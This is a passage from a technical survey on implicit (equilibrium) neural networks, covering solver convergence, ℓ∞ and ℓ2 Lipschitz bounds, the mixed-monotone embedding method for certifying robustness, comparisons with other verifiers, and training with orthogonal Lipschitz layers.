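Convex optimisation supplies other solvers. The starting point is that many activation functions are themselves solutions of small minimisation problems. For a convex function f, the proximal operator of f maps p to the number z that minimises

(z − p)²/2 + f(z).

ReLU is the proximal operator of the function f that is 0 for z ≥ 0 and infinite for z < 0, because the minimiser is then the nonnegative number closest to p. Davydov and colleagues cite a result that a function of one variable is a proximal operator exactly when its slopes are between 0 and 1, which is the assumption already made about φ.

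At the minimum, z − p + f′(z) = 0, where f′ stands for a set of slopes at any point where f has a corner. Setting z = x and p = Ax + Bu + b gives

(I − A)x − (Bu + b) + f′(x) = 0.

Solving the network therefore means finding a zero of the sum of two operators. The first is strongly monotone when μ₂(A) < 1, and the second is monotone because f is convex. Splitting methods work on the two operators in turn.

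The simplest is forward–backward splitting. For ReLU it becomes

x ← ReLU((1 − α)x + α(Ax + Bu + b)),

with the averaging inside the activation instead of outside. The ℓ2 theory guarantees convergence for α below 2m/L², where L = ‖I − A‖₂. For the two-neuron matrix, m = 1 and L² = 2.55, so α must be below 0.785. Each step multiplies ℓ2 differences by at most √(1 − 2αm + α²L²), which is lowest at α = 0.39, where it equals 0.78. The ℓ∞ analysis by Davydov and colleagues allows α = 0.8 for the same iteration and guarantees a factor of 0.6.

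The ℓ∞ guarantee also weakens more slowly as conditioning worsens. Let κ be the condition number L/m in ℓ2, and let κ∞ be the largest diagonal entry of I − A divided by 1 − μ∞(A). The best guaranteed error reduction factor per step is about 1 − 1/(2κ²) in ℓ2 and 1 − 1/κ∞ in ℓ∞. If both condition numbers are 10, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes, in the worst case, about 1,400 steps under the ℓ2 guarantee and 66 under the ℓ∞ guarantee. However, the two condition numbers of a given network can differ greatly.

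*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* recommends another method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting. It converges for any positive α and usually needs fewer iterations, but it requires the inverse of I + α(I − A), which a solver can compute once and reuse. For convolutional networks, the fast Fourier transform makes the inversion manageable.

A solver that needs fewer iterations can still take longer. On CIFAR-10, Jafarpour and colleagues trained one network with the averaged iteration and another with Peaceman–Rachford splitting. The averaged iteration took an average of 10 steps per solution and 75 seconds per pass through the training data, while Peaceman–Rachford took 5 steps and 102 seconds. The two networks satisfied different conditions, so the difference in time may not be due to the solver alone. On the smaller MNIST networks, Peaceman–Rachford was faster, but only by 0.3 seconds.

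### From a unique solution to a Lipschitz constant

A small change to the proof of contraction bounds how far the solution moves when the input changes. Let x and x′ be the solutions for inputs u and v, let δ = x − x′, and let e = B(u − v). Then

δᵢ = dᵢ(Σ aᵢⱼδⱼ + eᵢ),

where the sum now includes j = i. Choose the component i in which |δᵢ| is largest. Moving the diagonal term to the left and taking absolute values gives

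(1 − dᵢ(aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|))·‖δ‖∞ ≤ dᵢ‖e‖∞,

with the sum over j ≠ i. The left factor is at least 1 − max(μ∞(A), 0), dᵢ is at most 1, and multiplying by C enlarges a difference by a factor of at most ‖C‖∞. The result is the bound of Jafarpour and colleagues on the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant:

L ≤ ‖B‖∞‖C‖∞/(1 − max(μ∞(A), 0)).

El Ghaoui and colleagues earlier obtained the same formula with ‖A‖∞ in place of the maximum, which never gives a smaller bound. If μ∞(A) is negative, the bound can be improved further, because the derivation replaced dᵢ with 1 on the right while allowing it to be 0 on the left. Using the same dᵢ on both sides makes the denominator 1 − μ∞(A). For x = ReLU(−3x + u), this lowers the bound from 1 to the exact value, 1/4. Davydov and colleagues also report ℓ∞ estimates sharper than the 2021 estimates.

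Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, bounded the ℓ2 constant through the strong monotonicity parameter m. A short proof reuses the quadratic constraint from LipSDP. If pᵢ is the change in a neuron's input and δᵢ the change in its output, then δᵢ(pᵢ − δᵢ) ≥ 0. Here p = Aδ + e, so adding up over the neurons gives

‖δ‖₂² ≤ δ·Aδ + δ·e ≤ μ₂(A)‖δ‖₂² + ‖δ‖₂‖e‖₂.

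Rearranging gives

L ≤ ‖B‖₂‖C‖₂/(1 − μ₂(A)), or ‖B‖₂‖C‖₂/m if m = 1 − μ₂(A).

According to the 2022 review, the estimates of Pabbaraju and colleagues apply only to ReLU. The proof above requires only that the activation function's slope stay between 0 and 1, so this input-to-output bound also holds for tanh and the sigmoid.

Neither formula depends on a number of layers, unlike the product of layer norms for a feedforward network. Both grow without limit as the matrix measure approaches 1, so a network that barely passes the test for a unique solution can still have a Lipschitz bound too large to be useful. Training methods can keep the measure well below 1.

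### Neither norm always gives the better bound

The two-neuron network with y = x has ‖B‖∞ = ‖B‖₂ = 1.5, so its ℓ∞ bound is 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3. Since μ₂(A) = 0, its ℓ₂ bound is 1.5. Multiplying this by √2 for the two inputs gives an ℓ∞ constant of 2.12, which is tighter than 3.

The opposite happens for a network with A = 0 and B = C = I. Both formulas give 1, but converting the ℓ2 value multiplies it by 28 for 784 inputs. The ℓ∞ formula is usually the better first choice for image-sized inputs, but both are quick to compute.

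At u = (1, 1) the two scores are 0.86 and 1.71, so the margin is 0.86. The table uses the rule for separately bounded scores, which divides the margin by 2L.

| Source of the ℓ∞ constant | L | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| El Ghaoui and colleagues, sensitivity matrix | 6 | 0.07 |
| μ∞ with equal weights | 3 | 0.14 |
| μ∞ with weights 1 and 1.2 | 2.88 | 0.15 |
| ℓ2 bound multiplied by √2 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
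| Exact constant | 1.71 | 0.25 |

The sensitivity matrix |C|(I − |A|)⁻¹|B| applies whenever the Perron–Frobenius condition holds. It bounds the effect of each input on each output separately, which can show an attacker or a designer where the network is most vulnerable. The bound is loose here because |A| turns the self-damping of −1/4 into amplification of +1/4.

The weights in the third row of the table differ from those that gave the fastest guaranteed convergence. With unequal weights, the Lipschitz bound must also account for converting between the weighted norm of the state and the ordinary ℓ∞ norms of the input and output. The 2022 review does this with the factor ηmax/ηmin, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Weights of 1 and √3 lower μ∞ to 0.18 but raise the Lipschitz bound to 3.18. Weights of 1 and 1.2 give the smallest Lipschitz bound.

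Checking every on–off pattern of the two neurons gives the exact constant. When both are on, the output is linear in the input, with matrix (I − A)⁻¹B, whose largest row sum is 12/7, or about 1.71. The other patterns give at most 1.2, so the constant is 12/7.

Converting the ℓ2 radius gives a larger ℓ∞ radius than converting the ℓ2 constant. The ℓ2 margin rule gives a radius of 0.86/(√2 × 1.5) = 0.40, and dividing by √2 to fit an ℓ∞ box inside the ball gives 0.29. That is larger than even the 0.25 from the exact ℓ∞ constant, because the ℓ2 rule limits the combined movement of both scores.

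The same gain was possible in Jafarpour and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, where their networks had better certified ℓ∞ robustness than a monotone operator network. They multiplied the monotone operator network's ℓ2 constant by √3072, about 55, to convert it to an ℓ∞ constant, then applied the ℓ∞ margin rule. Converting the radius instead would have made that network's certified radii √2 times as large.

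All of these radii are far below the true radius of 1. Within the box of radius 1 around (1, 1), neither input is negative and the margin is (10u₁ + 2u₂)/14, which reaches zero only at the corner (0, 0). The Lipschitz bounds allow one score to fall while the other rises, but in this box both scores increase with both inputs.

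## Computing an output range for an implicit network

Interval propagation has no starting point in an implicit network, because the limits on one neuron depend on the limits on others, which may depend on the first. In *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour and colleagues treat all the limits as unknowns and solve for them together. Their equations define a second implicit network, called the embedding network, twice the size of the original. It takes lower and upper limits on each input and returns lower and upper limits on each output. They call the method mixed monotone and contractive because mixed monotonicity makes the limits valid and contraction makes them unique and computable.

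### Separating increasing and decreasing influences

The lower limit on a neuron must combine the smallest values of whatever pushes the neuron up with the largest values of whatever pushes it down. A decomposition function does this for a general map F(x, u), such as Φ(Ax + Bu + b). It is a function G(x, x̂, u, û) of two states and two inputs that meets three conditions for every component i:

- Gᵢ equals Fᵢ(x, u) when x̂ = x and û = u.
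- Gᵢ never falls when u rises, or when a component of x other than xᵢ rises.
- Gᵢ never rises when x̂ or û rises.

A map F is mixed monotone if there is a function G(u, û) that is nondecreasing in u, nonincreasing in û, and equal to F(u) when û = u. For F(u) = u₁ − u₂, one choice is G(u, û) = u₁ − û₂. Setting u to the lower input limits and û to the upper ones gives the smallest value of this F, and swapping them gives the largest.

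The second condition leaves out xᵢ, so Gᵢ may rise or fall as xᵢ increases. This is safe because a state that moves continuously inside a box can leave through the lower limit on xᵢ only after reaching that limit. At that moment, xᵢ equals its limit, so the neuron's effect on itself is the same in both equations, and only the other neurons can push the state out.

Jafarpour and colleagues cite a result that every locally Lipschitz map, meaning one whose rate of change is bounded near each point, is mixed monotone for some decomposition function. When the limits are ordered, component i of this function can be the smallest value of Fᵢ over all states between x and x̂ whose component i equals xᵢ, and over all inputs between u and û. When the limits are swapped, it is the largest value. The restrictive assumption is therefore contraction, since almost every network used in practice is mixed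 monotone.

Finding that smallest value is easy for an implicit network because each term of the weighted sum can take its worst value separately, as in the interval rule. For a general map, it can be as hard as the original verification problem.

### The embedding network

Let M be the Metzler part of A, which keeps the diagonal and the positive off-diagonal weights, and let N = A − M hold the negative off-diagonal weights. Write u̲ and ū for the lower and upper input limits, and x̲ and x̄ for the limits on the state. The superscripts + and − select the positive and negative entries of a matrix, as in interval propagation. The embedding network is

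x̲ = Φ(Mx̲ + Nx̄ + B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū + b),

x̄ = Φ(Mx̄ + Nx̲ + B⁺ū + B⁻u̲ + b),

with outputs

y̲ = C⁺x̲ + C⁻x̄ + c, ȳ = C⁺x̄ + C⁻x̲ + c.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of stability has

A = [ −1/4 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , −1/4 ], B = [ 1/2 , 1 ; 1 , 1/2 ],

with ReLU activations, no constants and y = x. Jafarpour and colleagues let u₁ range from 0 to 1/3 and u₂ from 1 to 2. The first neuron then receives between 1 and 13/6 from the inputs, and the second between 1/2 and 4/3. The only negative off-diagonal weight is the −1/4 from the second neuron to the first, so the equations are

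x̲₁ = ReLU(−x̲₁/4 − x̄₂/4 + 1),

x̲₂ = ReLU(3x̲₁/4 − x̲₂/4 + 1/2),

x̄₁ = ReLU(−x̄₁/4 − x̲₂/4 + 13/6),

x̄₂ = ReLU(3x̄₁/4 − x̄₂/4 + 4/3).

Their solution puts x₁ between 0.394 and 1.606, and x₂ between 0.636 and 2.030.

Both neurons are on for all these inputs, so the true state follows from a linear equation:

x₁ = (3u₁ + 9u₂)/14, x₂ = (13u₁ + 11u₂)/14.

The true ranges are 0.643 to 1.357 and 0.786 to 1.881. The embedding's ranges are wider because the equation for x̲₁ combines the smallest inputs with the largest value of x₂, which occurs only at the largest inputs. Like interval propagation, the embedding does not track which values can occur together.

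### Why the limits enclose the state

The proof runs the averaged iteration on both networks at once. Let α be at most α*, the largest step for which no neuron's self-connection overshoots. Suppose that x̲ ≤ x ≤ x̄ before a step, and that u lies between u̲ and ū. Let dᵢ again be the slope ratio of neuron i's activation. After the step, the distance from the lower limit to the state is

(1 − α + αdᵢaᵢᵢ)(xᵢ − x̲ᵢ) + αdᵢSᵢ,

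where Sᵢ collects the influence of the other neurons and the inputs:

Sᵢ = Σ Mᵢⱼ(xⱼ − x̲ⱼ) + Σ Nᵢⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + Σ B⁺ᵢₖ(uₖ − u̲ₖ) + Σ B⁻ᵢₖ(uₖ − ūₖ).

The first two sums run over j ≠ i. Every term of Sᵢ is a product of two nonnegative numbers or of two nonpositive ones, so Sᵢ is at least zero. The coefficient of xᵢ − x̲ᵢ is also nonnegative, because α is at most α*. The lower bound therefore never exceeds the state and, by the same argument, the upper bound never falls below it. By induction, this order holds at every step and therefore in the limit.

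Contraction guarantees that each of the two iterations converges to its own unique solution from any starting point. The final limits are therefore valid even if the initial guess was not, but the intermediate limits may be invalid. In the two-neuron example, starting with all limits at zero and α = 0.8 gives x̲₁ = 0.8 after one step, which is above the true minimum of 0.643.

To make every step valid, one can start from a box that contains all the true states. If x is already the solution for u, the iteration leaves it in place, and the induction shows that the moving limits continue to enclose it. Starting with both neurons between 0 and 3, the first three steps give these boxes:

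| Step | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 1.733 | 0.400 to 2.867 |
| 2 | 0.227 to 1.653 | 0.520 to 2.107 |
| 3 | 0.379 to 1.629 | 0.536 to 2.059 |

Each of them would be a valid answer if the computation stopped there.

The original network does not preserve order, because its second neuron inhibits its first. The induction also shows that doubling restores order if the doubled system stores −x̄ and −ū in place of x̄ and ū, in the sense that raising any component then never lowers another after an averaged step. For a single input, setting both limits equal to the true state solves the equations, so this order preservation makes the embedding an inclusion function.

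### When the embedding has one solution

The matrix of the doubled system is [ M , N ; N , M ]. In the row for neuron i, the self-weight aᵢᵢ is on the diagonal, and every other weight aᵢⱼ appears once, in M if it is positive and in N if it is negative. The row sum that defines μ∞ is therefore the same as in A. If each norm weight applies to both the lower and the upper limit of its neuron, the doubled matrix has the same matrix measure as A.

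Both networks therefore have exactly one solution for every input if μ∞(A) < 1 for some choice of norm weights. They also have the same guaranteed contraction factor, which is 0.6 per step for the two-neuron example with equal norm weights. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, computing the limits takes as much computation as evaluating the original network twice.

Without contraction, a solution of the embedding equations may be useless or misleading. For example, the neuron x = ReLU(2x − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1. When the input is known exactly, the embedding equations are x̲ = ReLU(2x̲ − 1) and x̄ = ReLU(2x̄ − 1), so each limit can be 0 or 1. If both limits are 0, a certificate based on them would miss the solution x = 1.

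The test can also fail for a network that has only one solution. In one example, the first neuron excites the second with weight 2, and the second inhibits the first with weight −2. This network passes the ℓ2 test for a unique solution. If the first neuron receives an input of exactly 1, the states are x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.4. These values solve the embedding, but so do limits of 0 and 1 on x₁ and 0 and 2 on x₂. In the averaged iteration, any small gap between the limits grows until they reach this second solution.

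For ReLU neurons that stay on, this behaviour depends on one eigenvalue. With a fixed input, the gap w = x̄ − x̲ changes according to

w ← (1 − α)w + α(M − N)w.

The matrix M − N is A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. Its largest real eigenvalue is the lowest weighted μ∞ of A. If that eigenvalue is above 1, a gap can grow as long as the neurons stay on, so the condition can't be relaxed much for this embedding. Jafarpour and colleagues leave extensions to future work, including applying the method to monotone operator networks, which satisfy the ℓ2 condition.

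### What goes wrong with plain intervals

A more obvious extension of interval propagation treats the self-weight like any other weight:

x̲ = Φ(A⁺x̲ + A⁻x̄ + B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū + b),

x̄ = Φ(A⁺x̄ + A⁻x̲ + B⁺ū + B⁻u̲ + b).

These interval equations differ from the embedding only where a diagonal weight is negative. The embedding multiplies such a weight by the limit being computed, while the interval equations multiply it by the neuron's other limit.

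The neuron x = ReLU(−2x + 1), whose only solution is 1/3, shows the effect. The embedding has the same equation for each limit, x̲ = ReLU(−2x̲ + 1) and x̄ = ReLU(−2x̄ + 1), so it returns exactly 1/3. The interval equations are x̲ = ReLU(−2x̄ + 1) and x̄ = ReLU(−2x̲ + 1). Setting both limits to 1/3 solves them, but so does a lower limit of 0 with an upper limit of 1. Averaging does not make the interval iteration converge to 1/3, because each averaged step multiplies a small gap between the limits by 1 + α.

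With a weaker self-weight, the interval equations have one solution, but the range they give is still too wide. Let x = ReLU(−ax + u) with a between 0 and 1, and let u vary over a range of width δ in which all the limits stay positive. The state then varies over a range of width δ/(1 + a), which the embedding finds exactly. The interval equations give δ/(1 − a) because they turn self-damping into amplification, as the sensitivity matrix did. Their range is three times as wide as the true range for a = 0.5, and 19 times as wide for a = 0.9.

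The same thing happens in the contraction test. The doubled interval matrix is [ A⁺ , A⁻ ; A⁻ , A⁺ ]. A negative self-weight moves off the diagonal, so it enters the row sum with its absolute value. The matrix measure of the doubled interval system is therefore ‖A‖∞, and choosing the best norm weights lowers it only to the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of |A|. Strong self-damping can therefore make a network fail this test, even though it helps the network pass the embedding's test.

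If no neuron has a negative self-weight, M = A⁺ and N = A⁻, and the two methods coincide. This includes every feedforward network, because none of its neurons feeds itself. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2022) proves that solving the embedding equations for a feedforward network reproduces ordinary interval propagation layer by layer, so the embedding gives no tighter ranges. Such networks can always meet the contraction condition, because norm weights that grow fast enough from one layer to the next bring μ∞ as close to zero as desired.

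For implicit networks whose |A| has a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue below 1, Davydov and colleagues prove that the embedding's box always lies inside the interval box. This follows from applying interval steps to the embedding's solution. If a neuron has a negative self-weight, the first step replaces the neuron's own limit with the opposite one, which can only lower the lower limit and raise the upper one. Each further step enlarges the box or leaves it unchanged, and the boxes converge to the interval solution.

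### Checking the published example

The two-neuron network satisfies that eigenvalue condition, so its interval equations have one solution. The table compares that solution with the embedding and with a Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz row uses the nominal input from the original example, (1/4, 3/2). Every permitted input is within 1/2 of it in ℓ∞, so with a Lipschitz constant of 3, each score can change by at most 1.5.

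| Method | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.643 to 1.357 | 0.786 to 1.881 |
| Embedding | 0.394 to 1.606 | 0.636 to 2.030 |
| Interval equations | 0 to 2.167 | 0 to 2.958 |
| Lipschitz constant of 3 | −0.48 to 2.52 | −0.09 to 2.91 |

The embedding figures match those in Jafarpour and colleagues' paper, but the interval figures do not. The paper gives 0.0342 to 1.7265 for x₁ and 0 to 2.1026 for x₂, which do not satisfy its own interval equations. With x̲₁ = 0.0342 and x̲₂ = 0, the equation for x̄₁ gives 13/6 − 0.0342/4 = 2.158, not 1.7265.

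The printed values exactly solve a slightly different system, which uses M in place of the interval equations' A⁺ but keeps A⁻ in the other term. This system therefore counts every negative self-weight twice, once with each limit. The most likely explanation is a coding error. The printed box happens to contain the true ranges, but the double-counting rule is unsound in general. For x = ReLU(−2x + 1), it gives 1/5 for both limits, which excludes the true solution, 1/3. Because the printed interval box is much too small, the published comparison understates the embedding's advantage in this example.

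### How the embedding compares with a Lipschitz bound

The embedding's box always lies inside the box from the μ∞ Lipschitz formula. Take the input ball of radius ε around u, and let r be the largest distance from the state at u to any of its limits. Repeating the derivation of the Lipschitz bound for the component that attains r gives

r ≤ ‖B‖∞ε/(1 − max(μ∞(A), 0)),

here with equal norm weights. Multiplying by ‖C‖∞ recovers the Lipschitz box. The embedding does better when the actual weights and active neurons are less harmful than the worst row sums.

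At u = (1, 1), the two-neuron network has a margin of 0.86. The embedding bounds the change in x₁ by 18ε/11 and the change in x₂ by 24ε/11, so the lower bound on the margin stays positive for ε below 0.22. The μ∞ formula with equal weights certified a radius of only 0.14, but converting the ℓ2 radius gave 0.29, so the embedding does not always certify the largest radius among the methods that need little computation.

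### Bounding score differences directly

As in interval propagation, bounding the score differences directly is tighter than bounding each score separately. Jafarpour and colleagues collect these differences in a vector called the relative classifier variable. For correct class i, it has one component for each rival j:

zⱼ(v) = yᵢ(v) − yⱼ(v).

Let T be the matrix that computes these differences from the scores, so that each row has a 1 for class i and a −1 for one rival. Then z = TCx + Tc, and a lower limit is

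z̲ = (TC)⁺x̲ + (TC)⁻x̄ + Tc.

If every component of z̲ is positive, the class cannot change anywhere in the input box.

Multiplying T by C first lets the influences that two scores share cancel before the split by sign.

Suppose the two-neuron network has the output matrix C = [ 1 , 1 ; 1 , 2 ], so its scores are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. The relative variable y₂ − y₁ equals x₂, which is at least 0.636 over the same input box as before. The second score is therefore always larger, which certifies the class. Separate limits on the scores are not enough to prove this, because the lower limit on y₂ is 0.394 + 2 × 0.636 = 1.667, while the upper limit on y₁ is 1.606 + 2.030 = 3.636.

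A neuron contributes to the direct bound's gain over the separate one only if its weights to the two scores have the same sign. Its contribution is the smaller absolute weight times the width of its range. Here both neurons contribute with weight 1, so the bound on the margin improves by 1.212 + 1.394 = 2.606, from −1.970 to 0.636. No contribution is negative, so the direct bound is never worse than the separate one.

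### A stable class that the embedding cannot prove

With C = I, the two scores share no neuron, so the relative variable does not help. The true margin is again (10u₁ + 2u₂)/14, which is at least 1/7 (about 0.143) in this input box, so the class never changes. The method fails to prove this because the embedding's lower limit on the margin is negative, at 0.636 − 1.606 = −0.970.

One remedy is to split the input box. Cutting the range of u₁ into three equal parts and the range of u₂ into twelve gives 36 smaller boxes, and the embedding proves the class on each of them. As with feedforward networks, splitting is practical only when the network has few inputs.

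A better remedy uses the lower limits that the embedding has already produced. Both limits, 0.394 and 0.636, are positive, so both neurons are on for every permitted input. Each ReLU therefore acts as the identity, and the state solves the linear equation x = Ax + Bu. Solving it gives the exact margin formula, whose minimum is 0.143. At u = (1, 1), the same two steps raise the certified radius from 0.22 to 0.52. Beyond that radius, the embedding no longer guarantees that the first neuron stays on. In a larger network, the limits will not determine whether some neurons are on or off, and the equation then becomes a set of linear constraints like those in CROWN.

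A third approach would prove that the margin rises with every input. The minimum would then occur at the lower corner of the box, so solving the network once there would be enough to find it. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) certifies this kind of monotonicity, in the order sense, for the map from input to output in a special class of equilibrium models.

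### The test on handwritten digits

Jafarpour and colleagues tested the method on a 100-neuron implicit network. They trained it on MNIST for 15 epochs while keeping the weighted μ∞(A) at or below 0, then tried to certify all 10,000 test images at a range of ℓ∞ radii. The times are averages over ten runs for one radius.

| Method | Time for 10,000 images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 2.25 s | lowest nonzero curve |
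| Interval equations | 218.1 s | zero at every radius tested |
| Embedding, separate scores | 9.09 s | higher than Lipschitz |
| Embedding, score differences | 11.29 s | highest |

The embedding took about a millisecond per image, so its extra running time over the Lipschitz bound hardly matters at this size. Bounding the differences directly added about a quarter to the running time and gave visibly tighter certificates. The paper reports certified accuracy only as curves.

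The comparison with intervals is less informative than it looks, because the training constraint produces networks on which intervals do badly. Keeping μ∞(A) at or below 0 forces each neuron's self-weight to be at least as strongly negative as the weighted total of its connections from other neurons. The two methods differ in how they treat these negative self-weights. The negative self-weights also make it likely that the interval equations were not a contraction, which may explain why solving them took 24 times as long as solving the embedding.

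The interval baseline also used separate score ranges, so it did not benefit from the relative variable. If the MNIST test used the same code as the two-neuron example, its interval results do not come from the printed equations either. The experiment supports using the embedding to certify networks trained under the μ∞ condition, but it does not show that intervals fail on implicit networks trained with intervals in mind.

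The authors also attacked the network with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in the direction that most increases the error to first order. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted box after each one. Far more images survived these attacks than were certified, especially at larger radii. The attacks may have missed some vulnerabilities, which would explain part of this gap, but the two-neuron example shows that the embedding can lose a great deal of precision even when the network is perfectly stable.

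Equation 11 in the paper defines the network as robust at u if the maximum margin over the permitted inputs is positive. It should use the minimum margin. Since u is itself a permitted input, using the maximum would count every correctly classified image as robust at every radius. The error does not affect the method, because the embedding and the Lipschitz rule both bound the minimum margin from below.

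### Other verifiers for implicit networks

Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, use semidefinite programming to keep the relations between neurons that a box discards. The starting point is that x = ReLU(p) holds exactly when

x ≥ 0, x ≥ p and x(x − p) = 0.

Substituting p = Ax + Bu + b for all neurons gives polynomial constraints that describe the whole network without dividing it into layers. These constraints are nonconvex because they contain products of unknowns. The relaxation replaces the products with the entries of a matrix and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues.

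This relaxation requires a lot of computation. For 100 neurons and 784 pixels, a direct version has a matrix with 885 rows, and each image requires solving a separate program for every rival class. Davydov and colleagues consider the approach too computationally demanding to use during training. It suits small networks and individual inputs on which the embedding fails.

Wei and Kolter (2022) use interval bounds in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*. They also obtain the bounds from a fixed-point equation, and restrict the weights so that it has exactly one solution. Davydov and colleagues object that the conditions for convergence are strong and limit what the network can represent. For a network that meets the conditions of both methods, the embedding's box is at least as tight, so the main reason to choose plain intervals would be that the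 network was trained with them.

A third group of methods tracks the solver's iterations instead of writing equations for its limits. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller and colleagues enclose the states in a variant of a zonotope, a shape that describes each neuron as a centre value plus multiples of shared error terms. Neurons that depend on the same input share its error term, which can cancel when the verifier subtracts their scores. In the two-neuron example with C = I, where both neurons are always on, such a set could represent the states exactly and recover the minimum margin of 0.143.

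Müller and colleagues' verifier looks for a closed set that one solver step maps into itself for every permitted input, so it does not have to enclose every intermediate state of the solver. Because a convergent solver that starts in such a set can never leave it, the set contains the final state. The method relies on the solver's guarantee of convergence, so it can handle monotone operator networks that fail the embedding's μ∞ test. They report that it runs about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for such networks.

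The later paper *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to implicit networks, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Each noisy copy of an image has its own equilibrium, so a standard certificate with 100,000 samples requires 100,000 solutions per image, while the embedding requires the equivalent of two.

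## Training networks that can be certified

A network trained only for accuracy usually has a decision boundary so close to its inputs that even a perfect verifier could certify only a tiny radius. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a network built with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin changes much more slowly around the same image, and the certified radius is about 0.24.

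The usual training loss does nothing to prevent this. Let zⱼ be the score of the correct class minus the score of rival j. The cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−zⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. The loss falls whenever these differences grow, however close the boundary is. For a correctly classified image, scaling up every score therefore lowers the loss, although it leaves the certified radius unchanged.

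Adversarial training computes the loss on an attacked image instead of the original. This moves the boundary away from the data, but De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers cannot certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the permitted set, and reducing that lower bound does not tighten the upper bound that a certificate needs. Certified training controls the upper bound, either by fixing the sensitivity of every layer or by including a verifier's bounds in the loss. An implicit network also needs a constraint on A to keep its solution unique.

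### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the margin rule gives a certified radius of m(u)/√2 from one evaluation of the network. The standard building block is an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix W with WᵀW = I. It preserves the length of the difference d between any two inputs, because ‖Wd‖² = d·WᵀWd = ‖d‖².

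Spectral normalisation, a simpler method, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This also gives a constant of at most 1, but the bound can still be loose. In the earlier two-layer example, the matrices diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2) become diag(1, 1/4) and diag(1/4, 1). The network now computes ReLU(x)/4, so the margin at (1, 0.4) falls from 0.6 to 0.15. The certified ℓ∞ radius is still 0.15/2 = 0.075, because normalisation scaled the scores and the bound by the same factor.

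Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they stretch every direction equally, and a product of orthogonal matrices has norm exactly 1. Orthogonal layers also help with training. Small singular values shrink the gradients that pass back through a layer, so *LipSSD* (2026), which applies orthogonal layers to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1, not just the largest.

An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. One remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty is the same as one step of Björck orthogonalisation,

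W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. In practice, training can afford only a few steps after each update, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so.

A second remedy is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it. The matrix S = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −S, and

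exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + …

is then always orthogonal. For S = [ 0 , −t ; t , 0 ], exp(S) is a rotation by the angle t. The Cayley transform, (I + S/2)(I − S/2)⁻¹, replaces the infinite series with one matrix inverse. Luo and colleagues point out that it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, such as a half-turn.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because each one applies a small kernel across the whole image, and the equivalent matrix is enormous. If the edges of the image wrap around, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. One can make each of these matrices orthogonal, but every layer then needs a forward and an inverse transform.

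Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that if the kernel is small relative to the image, a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Their layers therefore shift some channels by one pixel in each direction and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after the shift.

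LipNeXt also builds the constraint into the optimiser. Each update multiplies W by exp(Δ), where Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. When Δ is small, a few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the training data, a singular value decomposition resets all the singular values of W to 1.

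Other designs build the activation function into the layer. For example, a CPL layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀReLU(θx + b),

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every θ. Sandwich layers place the activation between two matrices that the method constrains jointly. How much the choice of layer matters depends on the task. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) measures the share of states from which a controlled system provably stays within a safe region. For an inverted pendulum, the share was 59.5% with spectral normalisation, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 73.8% with Sandwich layers. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, all three gave between 5.3% and 5.4%.

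### Activation functions that preserve length

A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so it discards part of the change that an orthogonal layer passes on. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both weight vectors by √2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

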